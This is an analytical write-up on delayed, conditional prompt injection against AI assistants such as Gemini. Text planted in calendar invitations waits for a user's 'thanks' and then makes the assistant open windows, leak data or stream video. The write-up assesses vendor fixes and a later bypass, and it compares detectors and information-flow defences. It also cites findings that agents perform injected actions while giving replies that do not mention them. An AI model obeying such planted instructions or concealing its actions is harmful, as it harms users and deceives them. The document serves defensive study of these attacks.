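The average is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, just above the 2.4 required for "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

| Risk rating | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Video, windows, leaked emails, worm |
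| Very high | Leaked meetings, phishing |
| High | Abusive speech, boiler, lights, location |
| Medium | Spam, changing the calendar, file download |
| Low | False memories |

Ten of the 14 scenarios are rated high or above, which is 71%, but the paper gives 73% without explanation. The researchers may have counted video streaming twice, since it has two entries in their summary table, and 11 of 15 would be 73%. Counting only the 11 tested scenarios would also give 73%, since eight of them are rated high or above.

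The worm is rated critical and phishing very high, although the researchers tested neither. The likelihood score does not account for how often an attack works once Gemini has read the planted text. Its score for user interaction reflects how often people ask about their emails or meetings, and does not separately count the user's "thanks" that most of the attacks also needed.

However, the overall result does not depend on the narrow margin above 2.4. If every threat were only "likely", the next category down, the same ten would still be rated high or above. If every threat were "moderately likely", the number would fall to six. To dispute the paper's conclusion, a critic would therefore have to argue that the attacks are much less likely than the researchers thought, or the harms less serious.

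Google and Nassi and colleagues both rated the memory attack low. By their own rules, Nassi and colleagues should arguably have rated it medium, because their text describes the attack as very likely and its impact as minor, the same combination that made spam a medium risk. Their summary table instead lists the impact as negligible. Their rating also covers only false information. A saved instruction to promote an investment in every conversation, which the paper mentions as a possibility, could cause more trouble.

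Google's low rating came earlier and applied to a false memory. The researchers' high ratings apply to other attacks, such as those on windows, cameras and email. In its statement, Google gives these attacks no severity rating. It calls the techniques "theoretical" but describes the work to fix them as a high-priority effort. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Google rated the calendar attacks low while the researchers rated them critical.

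### Whether the fixes held

The best outside evidence that Google's changes worked comes from research that SafeBreach reported to Google in August 2025 and published in June 2026. SafeBreach tested Gemini's voice assistant by planting text in message notifications instead of calendar invitations. When the text told Gemini to open a window after the user said "yes" or "thanks", Gemini refused in every attempt. SafeBreach does not say how many attempts it made, but it had helped develop the calendar attacks and so had little reason to exaggerate the success of Google's defences.

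SafeBreach also found that Gemini had started checking web addresses before opening them, and seemed to reject any with extra parameters. That should make it harder to leak data the way the calendar tests did, by putting stolen meeting titles in the address.

SafeBreach then found another weakness in how Gemini matched a user's approval to an action. It reported the weakness on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed the mitigation on 14 November 2025.

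This weakness casts doubt on the calendar paper's estimate that a full set of defences would reduce every threat to medium risk or below. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker would then need considerable AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and possibly months of preparation. SafeBreach says it found the weakness by trial and error, and it reported the problem 52 days after Google's statement. Google's defences were not identical to the set Nassi and colleagues considered, but defeating defences like these may take much less effort than they assumed.

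Google attributed the November fix to improvements in its content classifier, so the fix might fail against wording the classifier has not learned to detect.

Google has a process for extending a fix beyond the attack that prompted it, according to Gavish, of its security team. The company collects attacks from its own testers, automated systems, the bug bounty programme and public reports. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it duplicates a known one and assign it to a team. Software then generates variations, and Google uses some of them to retrain its classifiers and holds back others to test the retrained classifiers. Finally, Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence.

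If Google followed this process for the calendar and SafeBreach reports, it has probably trained its classifiers on many conditional injections. The three public detectors that Szczepaniak and colleagues tested had no such examples in their training data. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no rates, either overall or for attacks that wait for a reply. He also warns that a company can't "solve" indirect prompt injection and then stop working on it.

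In trials by Szczepaniak and colleagues in August 2026, conditional injections succeeded against Google Assistant in half of 30 runs, nine months after Google had confirmed the SafeBreach fix. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 67%, but even 33% would be hard to reconcile with a complete fix.

Several things could explain why this result differs from SafeBreach's failed attempts in 2025. The 2026 trials used 30 different conditional prompts, and some may have been unlike anything the classifier was trained on. The text may have reached the assistant by a different route. Google may have changed the product between the two tests, or the researchers may have tested a version with fewer protections. The researchers do not state which version they tested or how the text reached the assistant, so it is unclear from the trials which of Google's defences failed,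 or whether all of them were active.

The paper also does not report whether Gemini requested confirmation before acting. The recorded outcomes include operating home devices, deleting calendar events and streaming video, which closely match the operations for which Google had promised in 2025 to require explicit approval. If Gemini requested approval and the tester gave it, the trial shows little about whether the attack would work on a careful user. If Gemini did not request approval, the promised confirmations were missing or the attack bypassed them.

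Szczepaniak and colleagues were still notifying the affected companies when they released their paper. They are withholding the details of each attack until every company has been notified and given the standard time to fix the flaws. Google may not have had a chance to review the findings when the paper came out, so the lack of a fix at that point would not show that it had rejected them.

### Evidence of use by attackers

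Researchers carried out the documented attacks on Gemini. *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a record in the online AI attack catalogue PromptRiskDB, labels Rehberger's first demonstration an exercise. It does not link the case to a CVE, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability.

Szczepaniak and colleagues describe trigger-based injection as "already demonstrated in the wild". They seem to mean that the technique works outside the laboratory, not that criminals have used it, because the attacks on live products that they cite are researchers' disclosures.

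Google's Andy Wen told WIRED in 2025 that malicious hackers had not exploited the calendar vulnerabilities. This is the most direct evidence from Google, which can examine records that outsiders cannot. But a delayed attack could be hard to trace even in those records, because the instruction arrives in an earlier turn. Wen also spoke before the SafeBreach report came out and before the 2026 trials, so his statement doesn't cover any use of the technique since then.

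### Other companies' products

In September 2024, Rehberger showed that planted text could make OpenAI's ChatGPT save false details about a user. According to Techzine, Google and other chatbot developers then restricted changes to long-term memory. A few months later, his attack on Gemini got past such a restriction.

Microsoft said the behaviour in Rehberger's test of Copilot did not require immediate servicing. The test involved no delayed actions, so Microsoft was not judging them.

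The confirmation steps in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT Actions could still work when an injection waits for a later reply, because they appear when the agent tries to act. But they are not specifically a response to untrusted content. Users see the same kind of question whether a command came from their own request or from a stranger's file, so they may have no reason to look more closely at the file's command.

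The August 2026 trials of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot do not show how well such questions protect users, because the testers may have turned the questions off or approved every command.

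## Detecting planted conditions and restricting later actions

Software can stop the lamp attack at two points. It can detect the planted condition when the calendar's output arrives, before the assistant's model reads it, or it can hold back the lamp call after the user says thanks. Detection leaves the rest of the chat unrestricted, but a condition the detector misses can still take effect. Restricting later actions works without detecting the condition, but the software has to keep track of which text came from a stranger, no matter how many messages follow.

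### How DeFuse reads a document

Szczepaniak and colleagues built a detector, DeFuse, specifically for conditional injections. It examines whatever a tool has retrieved, in four steps:

1. DeFuse cuts the text into overlapping windows of 15 words, starting a new one every five words.
2. FastText, a simple method of turning words into numbers, represents each window as a list of 384 numbers.
3. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
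4. The highest score of any window becomes the score of the whole document, and the software blocks the document if that score is above a threshold.

A planted sentence can fill a whole window, so the surrounding text doesn't dilute the signal. DeFuse did equally well whether the planted text was at the start, middle or end of a 100-word email. It also identifies the window that triggered the detection, so a person could check it.

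The researchers trained DeFuse on 7,844 examples. Half were conditional injections from their generator, and half were ordinary emails from a standard research collection of the energy company Enron's internal mail. They kept the injections separate from the emails so that DeFuse could not learn to associate an attack with the topic of the surrounding document.

They also tried 19 other combinations of text representation and classifier, some using more elaborate representations that capture the meaning of a sentence, and none did better. On a laptop without a graphics processor, the simple version took about 1 millisecond for a short document and under 10 for one of 2,000 words. On short documents, Prompt Guard 2 took about 31 milliseconds and PIGuard about 43.

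### The price of a 3.0% success rate

The researchers retrained Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard on conditional injections too, then applied all three detectors to the logs of the Llama-3.3-70B agent in AgentDojo.

| Detector | False-positive target | Conditional injections that still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, retrained | 1% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 1% | 8.1% |
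| DeFuse | 1% | 25.8% |
| DeFuse | 5% | 3.0% |

DeFuse's two results differ so much because of how it scores harmless text. About 4.5% of the harmless tool results scored 0.9999 or higher, practically the maximum, so no threshold could flag just 1% of them. The researchers had to use a threshold that flagged only 0.10%, and it missed most of the successful attacks.

At the 5% setting, DeFuse wrongly blocks about one in 20 harmless tool results. If its errors are independent, an agent that reads ten harmless tool results for a task has about a 40% chance of having at least one blocked.

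The table also doesn't show that DeFuse is better than the retrained detectors. DeFuse's 3.0% was measured at a permitted false-alarm rate five times as high as theirs, and there are no results for the other two at 5%. The paper is inconsistent about the training data. According to the main text, DeFuse was trained on the same collection as the others, but according to the appendix, it used a separate one and so shouldn't be compared with them directly.

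The improvement from retraining is the stronger result. Before retraining, attacks succeeded in 22.7% of runs with Prompt Guard 2 and 31.7% with PIGuard. The detectors' design stayed the same, so much of their earlier weakness came from a lack of suitable training examples.

Retraining also made both detectors flag harmless Wikipedia text. At their default thresholds, neither had flagged any of it before retraining. After three passes through the training data, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47% of it and PIGuard 39%. Stopping Prompt Guard 2 after one pass avoided these false alarms, but it then caught only 33% of conditional injections hidden in Wikipedia text, compared with 76% after three. Developers who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the false alarms, because accuracy was slightly higher after the third pass.

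Imperative injections also succeeded 12.9% of the time with the retrained Prompt Guard 2 and 8.0% of the time with the retrained PIGuard. Meta-SecAlign stopped all of those, so the researchers recommend using a detector together with a model trained like Meta-SecAlign.

### False alarms in long documents

Because the highest-scoring window decides the result, a long document gives DeFuse more chances to be wrong. Suppose each harmless window has a probability *p* of raising a false alarm. If the windows are independent, the chance that none of *N* windows does so is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which leaves:

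*chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

A harmless 100-word email has 18 windows. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows (*p* = 0.01), the chance of a false alarm on that email is about 17%. For their 2,000-word test documents, the researchers use *N* = 402 windows, which gives 1 − 0.99^402, or about 98%. The detector would therefore block nearly every harmless document of that length.

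Neighbouring windows share ten words, so they aren't independent, but the measurements follow the same pattern. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, DeFuse flagged 31% of harmless documents at 100 words, 86% at 500 and all of them at 2,000. Between 50 and 1,000 words, the results fit a false-positive rate of roughly 2% per window.

A developer can correct for document length by rearranging the formula to find the false-alarm rate allowed per window. For a document with 402 windows, keeping false alarms at 5% requires a rate of at most about 0.013% per window. DeFuse seems able to work at such strict settings. With a threshold high enough to flag none of the 500 harmless 2,000-word documents, it still caught 96.8% of the injected ones.

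Without that correction, a threshold that works for email fails on other kinds of documents. The researchers set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless Enron emails, then used it on whole documents from other collections, where it flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles and 84% of long government reports. A list of the week's appointments is usually short, so this problem would matter less in the lamp example than for an assistant that summarises reports.

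### Unfamiliar wording

To test DeFuse on new wording, the researchers trained it on injections made from 70% of their sentence patterns, framing, condition words, triggers and actions, and tested it on injections made from the other 30%. They repeated this with ten different splits. On the more natural of two sets of phrasing, DeFuse caught 88.0% of the unfamiliar injections and flagged 4.7% of harmless documents.

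That is a fair test of whether DeFuse had just memorised its examples. But both groups covered the same kinds of harm, and the unfamiliar wording came from the researchers' generator, not from someone trying to fool the detector. DeFuse recognises a condition by its outward form, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested it against an attacker who adapts the wording. It would probably score below 88.0% against a determined attacker.

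Harmless requests can also pair a condition with an action, as when an email asks the reader to ring a neighbour if a parcel arrives. The researchers tested harmless emails, encyclopedia articles, web pages and reports, but did not choose any of these collections for its conditional requests. False alarms could be more common in an inbox with many such requests.

### A label that lasts beyond one turn

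A planted condition that goes undetected is less dangerous if the software keeps track of whether untrusted text is in the chat. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger recommends that once untrusted data has entered a chat, all sensitive tool calls should require the user's confirmation. Unlike the same-turn restriction, this rule would stay in force after the user's next message. The user could still use the tools, but would have to confirm each sensitive call.

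In the lamp example, the software would label the chat as untrusted when the calendar returned an outsider's invitation. The label would remain after the user's "thanks", so when the model then tried to switch on the hall lamp, the software would require the user's confirmation. It would not need to detect whether the invitation contained an instruction.

The drawback is that the label covers the whole chat. A user who checks the calendar and then asks to turn off the bedroom light would have to confirm that request too. Someone who starts most chats by asking about email could have to confirm almost every sensitive action.

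Removing the label safely is also difficult. Deleting the invitation from the context is not enough if the assistant's answer repeated the condition or an automatic summary of the conversation kept it. Anything the assistant writes after reading untrusted text would need the same label, including entries it saves to memory.

### Tracing the source of each action

Information-flow control, an older security technique, can make such restrictions more precise. Software labels data according to its source, passes the labels on when one piece of data affects another, and checks them before an action. Integrity labels record how far the system can trust the source. The checks run in ordinary code outside the model, so instructions in planted text cannot override them.

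*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to a record of everything an agent has read and done. It turns the record into a graph that links each tool call to the text it depends on. A separate registry describes the tools, including effects that don't appear in the conversation. For example, it can record that a folder downloaded from a web address should inherit that address's level of trust. A similar entry for a memory tool could keep a stranger's text labelled in later chats.

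AgentArmor then gives each item in the graph a low, middle or high integrity level. An item with one or more sources takes the lowest level among them. AgentArmor blocks any action that requires a higher level than its sources provide.

In the lamp example, the graph should link the call to both the user's "thanks" and the outsider's invitation. The user's message has high integrity but the invitation has low integrity, so the call gets a low level and AgentArmor blocks it. But if a user asks for the lights to go off at "goodnight" and later says it, the call depends only on the user's own messages. It can go ahead without asking the user to confirm, even if the chat also contains a stranger's email.

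AgentArmor's weak point is how it finds the links. It uses a language model to identify which earlier prompts and tool results led to the proposed action. If that model identifies only the user's "thanks", the lamp call gets a high level and passes. The code then applies its rule correctly to a wrong account of where the action came from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the model's reasoning is correct.

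Two other designs from 2025 also use information-flow control. Wang and colleagues describe CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, as generating a program to carry out the user's request and controlling how data can move through that program. They classify FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, among systems that label data and limit how it spreads between components.

Wang and colleagues compared AgentArmor with CaMeL on AgentDojo. They also tested Progent, which writes and updates task-specific rules about which tools the agent may use.

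| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% | |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% | 20.89 s |
| Progent | 2% | 64% | 11.24 s |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% | 46.72 s |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. AgentArmor let a few attacks through but kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness. These figures come from AgentArmor's developers, who had an interest in their system comparing well, so the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL in particular needs an independent check.

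AgentArmor's small loss also applies only when there is no attack, because it responds to an attack by abandoning the whole task. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 72% of tasks without an attack and 48% with one. An attacker who could not switch on the lamp might still prevent the user from getting an answer about the calendar.

AgentArmor has particular trouble when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file. Allowing this may let a planted instruction through, while forbidding it makes some legitimate requests fail. A reply of "yes, go ahead" to an assistant's offer raises a similar problem, because the details of what the user accepted are in the assistant's message, which may contain copied text.

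CaMeL should do well if it plans only from the user's latest message, since a reply like "thanks" doesn't call for a program that uses the lamp. But people often say things like "move the second one to Friday", which make sense only with the assistant's previous answer. If the planner reads that answer, any untrusted text in it must keep its label. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalArmor* that they could not apply CaMeL to a test in which the agent converses with a customer. CaMeL's 0% result is therefore weak evidence about attacks that depend on a later reply.

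### Measuring what led to a tool call

CausalArmor, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, infers the source of an action without asking a model to explain it. When an agent is about to use a sensitive tool, CausalArmor removes one piece of text at a time and measures how much less likely the tool call becomes:

*influence of X = log P(call | all the text) − log P(call | all the text except X)*

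CausalArmor compares the influence of each tool result with that of the user's request, after dividing both by the length of the tool call. If a tool result has more influence, another model removes the instructions from it. CausalArmor also blanks out everything the assistant wrote after that result, then has the agent choose its next action again. A smaller model, usually Gemma-3-12B, calculates the probabilities used to measure influence, because they aren't available from many commercial models.

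On AgentDojo's standard attack, CausalArmor cut the success rate on Gemini-2.5-Flash from 32.5% to 0.6%. In the customer conversations, where an attacking model adapted its text to what the agent and customer said, the rate on Gemini-3-Pro fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. The effect on usefulness varied, though Kim and colleagues describe it as small. Without an attack, Gemini-2.5-Flash completed slightly more of AgentDojo's tasks with the defence, while Gemini-3-Pro's completion rate fell from 92.8% to 86.6%, six fewer of the 97 tasks. The agents also took 22 to 30% longer.

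Kim and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this check by spreading an attack over several steps. They say a successful attack usually still needs a "decisive trigger", a piece of untrusted text that turns the earlier material into an immediate command, and that the influence then concentrates on that piece. Their examples fit this account, because each has an instruction in a tool result telling the agent what to do next.

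In the lamp example, however, the call needs both the planted condition and the user's own "thanks" to trigger it. Removing either should make the call very unlikely, so both have a large influence, and the result of the comparison depends on which removal lowers the call's probability more.

Suppose the chance of a lamp call is 1 in 100,000 with "thanks" but without the planted title, and 1 in 1,000 with the title but without "thanks", because the model occasionally acts too early. Removing the title then has the greater effect, and CausalArmor flags it. If the two probabilities were swapped, the user's message would have more influence and the lamp call would go ahead.

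The claim that influence concentrates on one untrusted piece of text therefore doesn't hold here, but CausalArmor might still catch the attack. A bare "thanks" hardly ever leads to a lamp call on its own, which makes detection more likely. A developer could also set a stricter margin that flags a tool result even when its influence is slightly below the user's. Detection could depend, too, on which user message counts as the request. If it is the original question about the week, removing it would barely affect the lamp call, and the planted title would stand out.

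A condition is harder to catch once the assistant has copied it into a reply. CausalArmor treats tool results as untrusted, but not the assistant's earlier replies. When it removes the calendar's output, the copy is still there, so the lamp call may remain just as likely, and the planted title would then appear to have almost no influence. CausalArmor's blanking of later replies would remove the copy too, but only after the check has flagged something. Labelling replies that draw on untrusted text would close this gap.

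Kim and colleagues did not test a condition that waits for the user's own words. They recognise that influence might be spread across several pieces of text, and suggest that future work measure groups of them together. A two-turn version of their experiment could show how the check handles shared influence and the copied condition.

### What a confirmation should show

AgentArmor and CausalArmor intervene without consulting the user. A confirmation step lets the user decide. The user knows whether they wanted the lamp on but may not know why the assistant is asking, so they need to see the action, its target, and the origin of the request, such as an invitation and its sender. The software can take the action and target from the tool call.

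The origin of a requested action matters most in a delayed attack, because the timing makes the action look like a response to the user's own message. If a confirmation prompt only asks "Switch on the hall lamp?", the user could mistake it for a harmless misunderstanding. If the prompt also shows that the request came from an outsider's invitation, the user has a reason to refuse and delete the invitation.

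The software needs labels or a record of sources to identify the origin, and these may be wrong. If it has linked the lamp only to the user's "thanks", it will tell the user that they made the request themselves, which is worse than giving no origin. When several sources could be responsible, the prompt should list the untrusted one.

The user should give approval through a button or another control outside the chat, and the approval should cover only the tool call shown on the screen. If the assistant changes the recipient or the amount, the software should ask again.

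### Too many questions

Even a clear question loses its value if people see it constantly. Suppose one in every 1,000 tool results contains a planted condition, and a detector with a 5% false-positive rate prompts the user about each result it flags. Among 1,000 results, the user would get about 50 false warnings and at most one real one. After a few weeks, many people would probably approve the real one too.

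Under Rehberger's rule, the software questions the user less often in one respect, since reading an email doesn't trigger a question until the assistant tries to use a sensitive tool. But it then asks about every sensitive call, including those the user just requested. Tracing each action to its source could remove many of these questions, because the software would ask only when untrusted text had contributed to the action.

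Developers can also vary the response with the possible harm. Interrupting the user with a question is probably worthwhile before unlocking a door or sending a file, but may not be for a lamp. The AgentArmor and CausalArmor experiments don't show how quickly users would tire of such questions, because none of their success rates depends on people answering them.

### Notices, delays and undo

Software that doesn't ask the user before acting can still report the action afterwards. The assistant's reply is a poor place for that report, because Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, found that an agent can carry out an injected action and then give a normal-looking answer that doesn't mention it. They measured what the reply disclosed but didn't test whether real users noticed, and people may overlook an action even when the reply mentions it.

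The software that runs the tool should therefore produce the notice, as Gemini does when it saves a memory. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger advises users to watch for that notice and review their saved information regularly. For other tools, a list of recent actions would help in the same way, especially if it recorded both the text that led to each action and the message just before it.

A notice is most useful while the user can still reverse the action, and that depends on the tool.

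| Action | Can the user reverse it? | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on a lamp | Yes, at once | A notice with an undo button |
| Deleting an event | Yes, if the calendar keeps deleted events | A notice and a period for recovery |
| Saving a false memory | Yes, but it may already have affected other answers | Confirmation and a list of saved entries |
| Sending an email | Usually only before it leaves | Confirmation, or a delay with a cancel button |
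| Sending data in a web request | No | Confirmation before the request |

A cancellation delay holds an action for a short time after the model requests it, which gives an attentive user a chance to stop an email, for example. The delay works poorly against a trigger like "thanks", because someone who has just ended a conversation may put the phone away and miss a ten-second chance to cancel. For actions that the user can't reverse, it is safer for the software to wait for the user's approval.
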